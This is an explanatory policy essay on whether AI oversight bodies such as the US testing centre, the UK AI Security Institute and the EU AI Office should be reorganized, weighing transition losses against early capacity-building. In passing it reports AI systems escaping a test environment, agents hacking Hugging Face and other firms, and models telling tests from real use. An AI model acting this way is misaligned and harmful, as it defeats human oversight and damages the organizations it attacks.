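# Should AI oversight bodies be reorganized while AI capabilities are changing fast?

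## What AI oversight bodies do and what it means to reorganize them

An AI oversight body is a public organization that tests, supervises or sets rules for developers of advanced artificial intelligence, whether or not it can compel them to do anything. Governments began founding such bodies in late 2023. Britain set one up that November, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that now have something similar. Governments have kept changing these bodies' names, missions and superiors, and are discussing further changes, while the AI systems the bodies are supposed to examine get better every few months. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether this is a good time to reorganize them.

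In late 2026, an official in Washington might have to decide what to do with CAISSI, the American testing centre. It has roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget, and says the centre has no permanent leader. Some in the administration want to route the testing through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Others have suggested moving the centre to another department or into the White House. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and hacked another organization, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. The official would have good reason to want a better body than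 this small, badly placed one, but a move would probably take up much of the staff's time for months while new models kept arriving.

### What the bodies do

The best-known task is testing models before release. A company gives the body's staff early access, and they check the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Only a government can do some of this testing well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave Gold the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use.

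That is one reason oversight bodies also gather information from developers. A developer knows what data it used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests, but usually keeps much of this private. Leading companies also run systems internally that are more capable than any that outsiders can examine.

Standards work, which gets less attention, covers codes of practice, shared test sets and testing software. Several other national institutes, for example, use Inspect, the British institute's open-source evaluation tool. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

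A body may investigate when something goes wrong. In early December 2026, the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and three other firms. Formal proceedings could open within the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A minority of bodies can also restrict a model or fine its developer.

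Three bodies will come up throughout.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It works through voluntary agreements with companies and cannot compel anyone; the White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

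The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. It tests models before release and researches their risks, but it is not a regulator and has no statutory right to see a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the British framework.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act and helps draw up the codes of practice that spell out their duties. It has been able to compel them to comply since 2 August 2026, when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

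The EU's powers show what compulsion means in practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them from weakest to strongest. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model, which may include access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. Developers face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for those who ignore a request or refuse access. Britain may acquire similar powers. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over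 foreign AI firms*.

### AI capability and oversight capacity

In this report, "AI capability" means what AI systems can do, and "oversight capacity" means what an oversight body can do in practice, given its staff, access, legal powers, money and leadership.

An oversight body can have some ingredients of capacity and lack others. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies and more than 125 staff (European Commission, *European AI Office*). However, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that uses the new powers over the most advanced models had only 36 people when those powers took effect. The British institute has about three times CAISSI's staff and a high reputation, but no legal powers. Its early access to models was interrupted for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, after the White House reportedly asked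 the companies to hold new models back until US agencies had finished their own reviews. In the United States, the power to stop a model lies outside the testing centre. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to pull two models, a step the company called overblown and without a basis in technical facts. Moving a body from one department to another may therefore improve one ingredient, such as leadership, without supplying the one it lacks.

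A capability jump is a rise in AI capability large enough to create a risk that the oversight body was not prepared for. Whether a rise counts as a jump therefore depends partly on the body. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws may be a jump for a team that has just lost its security testers, but not for one that still has good testers.

### Five kinds of reorganization

A reorganization is a change in which body does the work, whom it answers to or what its mission is. Hiring more testers is not one, and neither is a bigger budget. There are five main kinds:

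- Merging bodies. In 2003 the United States combined all or part of 22 agencies in a new Department of Homeland Security.
- Moving a body under a new superior. In 2026 CAISSI's officials received a request to report informally to an office of the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press.
- Creating a new body beside the old ones. The European Commission founded the EU AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).
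- Changing a body's mission or name. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
- Appointing a coordinator above several bodies. In 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the CIA and the other US intelligence agencies.

There is no reason to expect these changes to be equally disruptive, since they affect different parts of oversight capacity. A merger can affect all of them at once, because staff get new managers, computer systems have to work together, and someone has to decide whose rules apply. A new superior may leave the testers' work the same and change only who reads the results first. The White House arrangement could still have effects that a headcount would not measure. ABC News reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer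 to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

Creating a new body leaves the existing ones formally intact, but it has to hire from the same small pool of people who can evaluate an advanced model. Renaming a body causes little disruption by itself, but changing its mission can cause a lot, because it changes what scarce specialists work on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to help build a domestic industry of AI testing firms, which would require a political decision to widen its mandate, but they also warn that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff. The appeal of a coordinator is clear in Washington, where the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Office of the National Cyber Director all have a part in AI oversight. Appointing one need not interrupt any testing, but it adds a layer of administration, and a coordinator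 without a say over budgets may not be able to settle much.

Reorganizations of the same type can also differ in how much they disrupt the work. Moving CAISSI's testing to the NSA and moving it to another civilian department would both be transfers, but some of Gold's sources think the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the testing.

### The dip and the recovery

The usual worry about reorganizing an AI oversight body is that its capacity will fall during the change, because staff leave or spend their time on the reorganization, and agreements with companies may need renegotiating. Capacity later recovers and rises above its old level if the reform was a good one, but remains lower if it was a bad one.

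Transition loss is the oversight capacity missing between the start of the reorganization and the day the new arrangement works as well as the old one did. On the graph it is the area of the dip. If C₀ is the old level, C(t) the level at time t, and the dip runs from t₀ to t₁, then

transition loss = ∫ (C₀ − C(t)) dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reorganization cuts a body's capacity by 40 percent on the first day, and that capacity recovers in a straight line over ten months. The loss is half of 0.4 times 10, or two months of normal work. If the new arrangement is then 25 percent better than the old one, it takes another eight months to make up the loss, so the reform breaks even a year and a half after it began. Many reforms look worthwhile on such figures, but the total doesn't show when the capacity is lost. If AI capabilities jumped in the second month, the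 body would be at about two-thirds of its old strength, and the later improvement would come too late to help.

Nobody measures oversight capacity on a single scale, so the graph is only an aid to thinking. It also makes doing nothing look better than it is. The flat line before the reform shows what the body can do, but if AI capability is rising, the same capacity covers less of the problem each month.

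The relevant measure for a new body is its set-up time, which runs from the decision to create or reorganize it to its first competent use of its powers. The EU AI Office got its enforcement powers just over 30 months after the decision to create it. Part of that wait was deliberate, since the AI Act came into force in phases, and the office's staff spent some of it working with developers on a code of practice. Still, the office's set-up time is at least 30 months, because it could not use its enforcement powers before it had them and may take longer to use them competently.

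One way to reduce the dip is parallel running, or keeping the old body at work until the new one has shown that it can take over. This requires finding and paying for two teams.

### Monthly progress and laws that take years

Bengio and colleagues give the standard statement of the timing problem, which is that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Their example is a threshold on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, used to decide which models need stricter risk management. Developers have since found ways to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers, which a training threshold does not capture. They connect this to what they call an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that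 do not work, and those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

This is good evidence that statutes lag, but weaker evidence about reorganizations, many of which need no statute. The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision, and changing CAISSI's reporting line took only a request. But a later decision can undo changes made this way, which explains the interest in codifying, or giving a body created by executive decision a basis in statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill in June 2026 to codify the American centre. Officials can often get a quick change or a durable one, but they have trouble getting both, except perhaps in a policy window. A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, when a reform that was politically impossible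 can pass.

The mismatch in speed is a reason to start early, and equally a reason not to be halfway through a reorganization when the next jump in capabilities comes. Much depends on how far one expects a body's performance to drop during a reorganization and how soon one expects the jump. The people who argue about this hold roughly four positions. Some would give the existing bodies more staff, money and legal powers, and leave their structure alone. Others would build new capacity before the next jump, because set-up takes so long that a government that waits for the emergency will have nothing ready. A third group would reorganize during the crisis, because they think the policy window will close and the old arrangement will then stay for years. A fourth group would add more overseers and spread the work among them, so that no working body has to be reorganized and no single failure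 leaves developers unwatched.

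## The case for strengthening existing bodies and leaving their structure alone

According to the continuity argument, a government that faces rapid change in AI should give its existing oversight body more staff, money and legal power, and leave its structure alone until the danger has eased. The argument has four premises:

1. Reorganizing an oversight body lowers its capacity for a time.
2. The danger is highest during that time, since governments tend to reorganize when a crisis is under way.
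3. Some of the harm that a weakened body fails to prevent may be irreversible, so better work later cannot make up for it.
4. Most of the gains from reorganizing are available without it, if the government funds and empowers the body it already has.

The case for leaving working agencies in place is much older than AI oversight. After the attacks of September 2001, Paul Light, a scholar of government, told Congress, "if it ain't broke, don't move it." He explained in *Assessing the Department of Homeland Security* (Light, 2002) that an agency that works well where it is may not keep doing so in a new department. In the same testimony, he called the case for a homeland security department compelling because many agencies shared the work and badly needed coordinating, but he asked for a smaller merger than the president wanted.

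A reorganization takes longer to break even when compared with strengthening the existing body than when compared with doing nothing. The imaginary reorganization in the previous section lost two of ten months' work, brought a 25 percent improvement afterwards, and broke even with doing nothing after a year and a half. Suppose instead that more money and powers would have delivered half of that improvement immediately. Over the ten months, the strengthened body would do 11.25 months' worth of normal work and the reorganized one would do 8. The reorganized body would then gain an eighth of a month's work on the strengthened one every month, so it would need another 26 months to catch up and would break even three years after the start. If money and powers would have delivered four-fifths of the improvement, breaking even would take seven and a half years.

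The danger during the transition makes this worse. If a month of testing during the crisis is worth twice as much as a month afterwards, the three years become just over five. If some harms are irreversible, calculations like this favor the reorganization too much, because they let a good month in 2029 offset a bad one in 2027.

### How a reorganization lowers capacity

An oversight body can start to lose capacity as soon as a government announces a reorganization, before any changes take effect. Its head becomes temporary, either a candidate for the new post or about to leave, and few people in that position will start a two-year testing programme or confront a large developer. CAISSI had no permanent leader in 2026 anyway, so it already had part of this problem.

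Specialists leave when an oversight body is reorganized. People who can evaluate an advanced model have other offers, usually for more money, and not knowing who their next boss will be is a reason to accept one. If three people leave a team of about 30, they may be the only ones who know how to test for a particular danger.

During a reorganization, the managers who stay turn their attention to office space, job descriptions, computer systems and reporting lines. In 1995, the organization theorists William Barnett and Glenn Carroll distinguished this disruption from the effects of the new structure. The new structure may be better or worse than the old one, but the disruption, which includes learning new routines and building new relations with outsiders, always counts against the change.

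A transfer may also require new legal agreements, because permission to see confidential information often belongs to a particular office. CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, so no company would have to sign a new one with a different agency, and a company that disliked the old terms could try to renegotiate them. Companies would also want to know what else the new agency does, since sharing test results is riskier when the agency receiving them has the power to punish.

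Some of what a testing body needs isn't written into any agreement. Its staff learn whom to call at each developer, how to get a test running on a company's systems, and which answers to question further. These working relationships lapse when people on either side change jobs, and a new team has to rebuild them.

One change in structure also tends to force others elsewhere in the organization, a process Michael Hannan and colleagues described in 2003 as a cascade. The more central the unit where the cascade starts, the longer the whole organization spends reorganizing. For example, putting a testing centre under a new superior can bring new security rules, which change who may be hired and, in turn, what the centre can test.

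### What organization theory adds

The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organizations fail more often than old ones, which he called the liability of newness. In a passage reproduced in the web article *Liability of Newness*, he attributed this to people having to invent and learn new roles, at "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency." The staff are often strangers to one another, and outsiders have little reason yet to trust them.

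Hannan and John Freeman extended the point in 1984 to old organizations that change. On their theory, outsiders favour organizations that do the same thing reliably and can account for how they did it. Reliability requires stable structures and routines, which also make an organization slow to change. If an organization changes its core, which includes its mission, lines of authority and basic technology, it loses the routines that had kept it safe, and its risk of failure rises back towards that of a new organization. Changes outside the core should do little harm.

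The theory fits testing bodies fairly well. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in a study of US airlines from 1962 to 1985, note that pressure for accountability is especially strong where a product or service involves serious risk. Their example is medicine, where society insists on a licensed doctor and accepted procedures, sometimes more than on a full recovery. Similarly, a minister who reads that an AI model is safe to release usually cannot repeat the tests and has to judge them by who ran them and how.

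Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) tested the theory in *Resetting The Clock*, using data on 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. They estimated that a change immediately raised a newspaper's hazard of failure (the rate at which papers still in business closed) and that this effect faded with time, much like the dip and recovery that people fear for oversight bodies. A change also made another change of the same type more likely, and that effect faded too. The amount of harm depended partly on the newspaper's age when it made the change.

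Perhaps more usefully here, Light could not find a single American reorganization in seventy years that was not materially changed later. CAISSI is already on its third name, and officials are discussing where to move it next. A government that reorganizes in the hope of a lasting settlement should probably expect more than one period of disruption.

Still, the evidence on failure is mixed. Jitendra Singh and colleagues in 1986, and Heather Haveman in 1992, found no higher failure rate among organizations that changed. Barnett and Carroll's distinction may partly explain this, since a study that counts closures over several years combines the harm from making a change with the benefit of having made it. Newspapers in trouble were also probably more likely to try something new, which would make change look more dangerous than it was.

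### From newspapers to agencies

Unlike a newspaper, a government agency does not close for lack of customers. A government may abolish, move or rename an agency, and Light counted more than 50 pages of such cases since 1933 in an official manual, but a ministry can also keep funding a testing centre that no longer does good work. The newspaper study therefore cannot show how much an AI oversight body's work would deteriorate or for how long, which are the quantities that matter for transition loss.

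Reorganization may harm government agencies for the same reasons it harms newspapers, even where the same measure of harm doesn't apply. Staff in a ministry also need time to learn new roles. How much damage this does depends on how outsiders can respond. Readers and advertisers can leave a struggling newspaper, but AI developers can't stop cooperating with the EU AI Office, because the AI Act requires them to cooperate. They can stop cooperating with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because its agreements are voluntary. A bad year is therefore a greater risk for CAISI than for most agencies.

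Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that an organization that has spent decades outgrowing the risks of being new loses more by starting again than one founded in 2023. It therefore supports leaving an established safety regulator alone more strongly than it supports freezing the structure of a centre that is still working out its routines.

### The bills to put the American centre into law

In Washington, the case for continuity has taken the form of an effort to fund CAISI and write it into law in its current place. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, leads the effort, which builds on the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force, according to MeriTalk. The White House has shown some sympathy. Its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

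Obernolte introduced his main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in June with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. As first drafted, it would keep the centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, where it already sits, and leave the question of moving it for later. The secretary of commerce could, but would not have to, study whether to transfer the centre to another agency of the department or make it an agency of its own. The draft does not provide for a study of moving it to the NSA or the White House.

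The bill would strengthen some ingredients of oversight capacity and leave others as they are:

- Staff: the secretary could appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual hiring rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.
- Money: Congress would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.
- Leadership: the secretary would have to appoint a director within three months. The director would take part in White House processes on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
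- Access: companies could sign voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified testing.
- Legal powers: none. The text rules out any power to regulate or enforce, and bars governments from using what a company shares to regulate the related activity.

Supporters of continuity might dislike that the draft calls the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, a name it did not have in June and does not have now. Codification would also take time to have an effect, since the centre would have 180 days just to define which systems it covers.

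The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to none. The committee's record of the session shows that members added to the centre's work without increasing its funding. By voice vote they accepted amendments on standards for AI agents, on research into explaining how AI systems work, and on tracking AI that does AI research on its own. Obernolte, who had called the centre's $20 million "insufficient," withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew one to lift the cap on technical experts, and said that nobody yet knew the right figures, as Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be higher than even the amendments proposed, but that the committee should not endanger the bill's progress.

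Twenty million dollars would double what Congress allowed the centre for 2026 but would still be only about a quarter of the British institute's budget. The sum is also an authorization, which only permits spending, so Congress would have to appropriate the money separately each year.

A more ambitious plan had appeared three weeks earlier. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would write the centre into law and give it $300 million over three years. It would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. The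 draft comes closer to what the continuity argument requires, because CAISI is short of information as well as money.

For three years, however, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Trahan's office replied that the safety rules in California, New York and Illinois would become federal ones, which state attorneys general could still enforce. Even so, the draft tied strengthening the federal body to limiting what the states could do, so it would have changed the structure of oversight that it was meant to leave alone.

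Neither plan has become law. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments from developers, with duties that grow with their size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A month later Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a September committee session on the bill and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

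The codification bill has also stalled. As of 18 November, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker listed no action on it after the June vote (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, notes that Democrats then take over the majority. Unless Congress passes the bill in December, perhaps as part of a larger bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They may find allies in a new group of 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded to promote AI safety legislation despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Smalley (2026) reported on the group in November in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

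This history casts doubt on the premise that a government can get most of the gains without reorganizing. The gains may well be available, but they have been slow to arrive, even with a unanimous committee and a summer of alarming incidents. If the money and powers in the earlier example come a year late, the reorganized body catches up after two years instead of three. Strengthening an existing body avoids the losses of a transition, but may need the same scarce attention from Congress that a reorganization would.

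### Is the existing body good enough?

The continuity argument works only if the existing body is worth strengthening. Some of its defects would remain if it moved to another department. A centre with 30 staff and no permanent director would have the same problems after the move, and probably fewer staff for a while. Light said bluntly that moving agencies that work badly does not fix them. Money, hiring powers and a director would address these problems directly, and the House bill contains all three, though on a small scale.

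Other defects come from a body's place in government and whom it answers to. If officials above the centre can alter its findings to please the industry, as critics of the White House arrangement fear, a larger budget will not protect those findings. Better testing will not stop a dangerous release if the law keeps the results from anyone who could act on them. A government can fix that by changing the law without moving the centre, but making the centre independent of the officials above it usually requires changing whom it answers to, which is a reorganization.

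Most of CAISI's known weaknesses are shortages, so the argument for strengthening it without restructuring it is fairly strong. The argument is stronger still against the proposal to move its testing to the NSA. Light's rule of thumb was that a merger should combine only agencies that share at least half of their mission. CAISI tests for hacking abilities, which are the NSA's business, but it also works on chemical and biological risks and on voluntary industry standards, which mostly are not.

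The argument also depends on a calmer time coming. Advice not to reorganize in the middle of a crisis is useful only if the crisis will end, and it is much less certain that the danger from AI will fall than it was for a bank run or a hurricane. If a month of testing will be worth twice as much next year as it is now, losing two months to a transition will do twice as much harm then, and a government that must reorganize at some point should do it straight away. The worry about irreversible harm would then be a reason to reorganize sooner. The House bill's provisions would expire five years after enactment, so Congress would have to decide at that point what to do with the centre, whatever AI models can do by then.

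## The case for building new capacity before the next capability jump

A government that expects the danger from AI to keep growing gains little by waiting for a calmer year. Supporters of early preparation expect this growth, and they argue that governments should start building oversight capacity now because it takes years to build and a government that starts in an emergency will finish too late.

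Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while building up the staff, information and legal authority to regulate well later. They call the strategy radical optionality because it is meant to leave governments with as many options as possible. It rests on four assumptions:

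1. There is a real possibility that "transformative AI" will arrive within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the systems exist.

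Winter and Bullock do not argue for the first assumption, so their case won't persuade a reader who rejects it. The fourth matters most for timing. They point out that specialists are scarce, and that it takes years to recruit them, set up secure testing and design powers that are both flexible and lawful. If a government begins only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

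Some measures need advance preparation more than others. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives a test for identifying them. Planners take a crisis scenario and find the last moment before a measure would become less effective or more harmful. They then ask whether a competent government could have the measure in place by that moment without any specific preparation. If not, it has to be ready beforehand. A minister can phone a company on the first day of a crisis and ask it to hold back a model, but a team that can judge whether the model is dangerous would probably have to be in place already, since hiring and vetting such people takes months.

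### Preparing to regulate without regulating

Winter and Bullock separate building the power to regulate AI from using it. They disagree with libertarians who would leave AI to the market, arguing that hardly anyone would do so with the private ownership of nuclear weapons and that transformative AI might matter as much to armies. They also disagree with people who want strict rules at once, such as a licence for every advanced model, because they think governments have been terrible at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

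The strategy is "radical" in how much it would spend. Its proponents argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being useless, a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history justifies the cost many times over. At those odds, a measure is worth funding if its benefit, when it works, is more than twenty times its cost. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, estimates that an American testing centre able to carry out the president's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million a year. A year's funding would have to produce about $1.7 billion in benefits when it worked, and preventing one bad cyberattack might be enough. But the same reasoning would justify almost anything with a one-in-twenty chance of helping. Skilled evaluators and the attention of Congress are also limited, however much money is available, so a government would still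 have to decide what to build first.

Winter and Bullock treat information as a high priority. Transparency requirements make companies publish facts about their models, which lets outside researchers check them. Reporting requirements make companies share information with a government agency in confidence, so they can include more sensitive detail. The burden can be very light. Under a rule that the Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the department dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

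They would also protect employees who warn the government about a danger even when nobody has broken the law. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company that released a similar model to the public without warning would probably break no law but could do significant harm.

By testing current models, a government learns about them and gets practice for testing future ones. The results are of little use if they don't reach the people who need them, so Winter and Bullock want secure channels between agencies, and between allied governments, to be in regular use before an emergency. They also want standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a government cannot control a system that a foreign power has already stolen.

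Winter and Bullock base their argument for flexible definitions on a California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Correcting the bill's threshold would have taken a new bill. Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update such definitions.

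Advocates of building capacity early consider hiring the most important measure. They want governments to recruit more talent than today's rules require and keep some in reserve. But companies pay far more than governments, American hiring procedures are slow, and the EU faces political pressure to balance its staff by nationality.

Winter and Bullock's first step for the United States is to codify and fund the Commerce Department's testing centre, which they call by its earlier name, CAISI, and expand its mandate. Someone who favours leaving existing bodies in place could accept nearly all of this, since only the expanded mandate would count as a reorganization. The two sides disagree more about new bodies. Watney wants a body to investigate AI accidents, modelled on the one that investigates American plane crashes, and an "observatory" that would use enormous computing power to find out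 how dangerous the strongest models can be. Both would probably hire some of the existing centre's evaluators, so creating them could cause a transition loss at the centre even if nobody reorganizes it.

### The argument from unequal errors

A common argument for building new capacity early is that waiting too long is a much worse mistake than building something that turns out not to be needed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the direction of human researchers who checked the facts. The report does not endorse the argument in general. For security measures, however, it recommends planning for the earlier of the plausible dates, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous AI capability is far worse than building the means to evaluate it before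 they are needed.

| | No capability jump | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | The government has spent money and experts' time too early, but keeps staff and tests that are useful for ordinary models. | The body can test the model and advise on a response, provided it is ready in time. |
| **Wait** | The government has saved the money and knows more about what to build. | Officials have to respond without trained staff or working tests, and may write bad rules in a hurry. |

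Suppose that building new capacity costs C, that the probability of a jump is p, and that the capacity would prevent harm worth H if the jump came. Leaving aside any other uses of the capacity, building is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C. If C is Watney's $84 million and H is $1 billion, p has to be more than 8.4 percent.

H is the harm that the new capacity would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the jump would do. If a testing centre could describe a disaster accurately but nobody had the power to stop it, H would be close to zero. The new body also has to be ready before the jump. If the chance of that were only one in four, the jump would have to be about 34 percent likely for building to be worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues concede that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, and conclude that governments should start at once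 with whatever they can do quickly. That advice is sensible, but it is also a reason to drop the slowest projects.

A government that waits this year can still build next year, so waiting is less final than the table makes it look. If a body takes two years to set up, a jump in the next two years would catch the government unprepared whether or not it starts now. Delaying for a year also leaves it exposed in the third year, so it should weigh the risk of a jump in that year against the benefit of knowing more. That risk should worry a government more if it thinks the danger is rising than if it expects a single jump soon.

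Sarma and colleagues also give the case against. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and premature rules can favour large companies over small ones, hold back open models and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. They also warn that the argument from unequal errors, taken far enough, can justify almost any spending on precautions. To avoid this, they favour investments that are useful whatever happens. A skilled testing team would qualify, but strict rules for one kind of model might not, so the argument is much stronger for building capacity than for regulating early.

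Starting early might also produce a better body. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, claims that gradual preparation is "significantly safer than a rapid scale-up." An agency that starts early has time to train staff and test its systems, whereas one that starts in a crisis may cut corners. Vaintrob was writing about how the US government should use AI in its own work, so the claim applies to oversight bodies only by analogy. One reader fairly objected that the claim was plausible but came with no evidence. Vaintrob gives reasons to expect a rush to go badly, but does not compare agencies that rushed with agencies that took their time. Vaintrob also mentions one danger of gradual work, which is that officials may get used to the risks.

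### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known statement of the timing problem is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), where David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to control while it is new, but that nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. He added that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

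*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) explains that a technology's effects are hard to foresee because they depend on what people make with it and how everyone else adjusts. Control gets harder over time because businesses and users come to depend on the technology as it is and resist changes to it. For example, countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

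Radical optionality is an attempt to escape the dilemma. A government would use the early years to learn and prepare, and wait to write rules until it knew what they should require. This addresses the government's ignorance better than it addresses resistance from companies. With a testing centre, the government can discover a model's effects sooner, but companies will keep gaining customers and political allies while it waits. By the time it tries to regulate, it may have the staff and legal powers but still lose the political fight.

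Collingridge himself was more cautious about building things. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep several options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover and correct quickly and cheaply. Where nobody knew what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs. He distrusted projects such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, which had long lead times, came in large units and needed specialized infrastructure.

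Collingridge was writing about technologies, but his advice fits oversight bodies rather well, and it supports choosing a small testing team over a large new department. Winter and Bullock treat a long lead time as a reason to start early, but Collingridge saw it as a warning about the project itself, because a large body that took five years to build would be hard to redirect if its founders had misjudged the risk. A government can address both concerns by building capacity in small pieces that are each useful within months, such as a reporting duty or a few more evaluators.

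Parson thinks experience has shown the dilemma to be less crippling than it sounds. Experts could not reliably calculate the risk of a nuclear accident or a plane crash, yet nuclear power and aviation have been very safe. They involve a limited number of facilities or standard designs, competent organizations run them, and engineers could add several layers of protection. But Parson also lists AI among technologies so loosely defined that controls may miss their target. If only about five companies would have had to report under the Biden rule, developing the most advanced models is a little like running nuclear plants, although the ways people use those models are not. An early oversight body will probably do better if it concentrates on the developers.

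### Objections to building early

Winter and Bullock's second assumption, that nobody knows what the risks will be, makes it hard to build an institution to deal with them. Watney gives an example of how quickly expert opinion can change. Two or three years ago, people working on AI safety mostly wanted developers to include safety research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that developers should leave this research out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. An institution founded to promote the earlier advice would now be giving the wrong advice.

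Winter and Bullock propose building capacity that is useful against many risks and keeping definitions flexible. This works well for reporting duties and secure channels, but less well for specialists, because a team of biologists cannot quickly become security testers when a model starts breaking into networks. Parson suggests that controls adopted in ignorance should be able to loosen as well as tighten. A similar rule for staffing would be to hire some people on short contracts and expect to change the mix of expertise.

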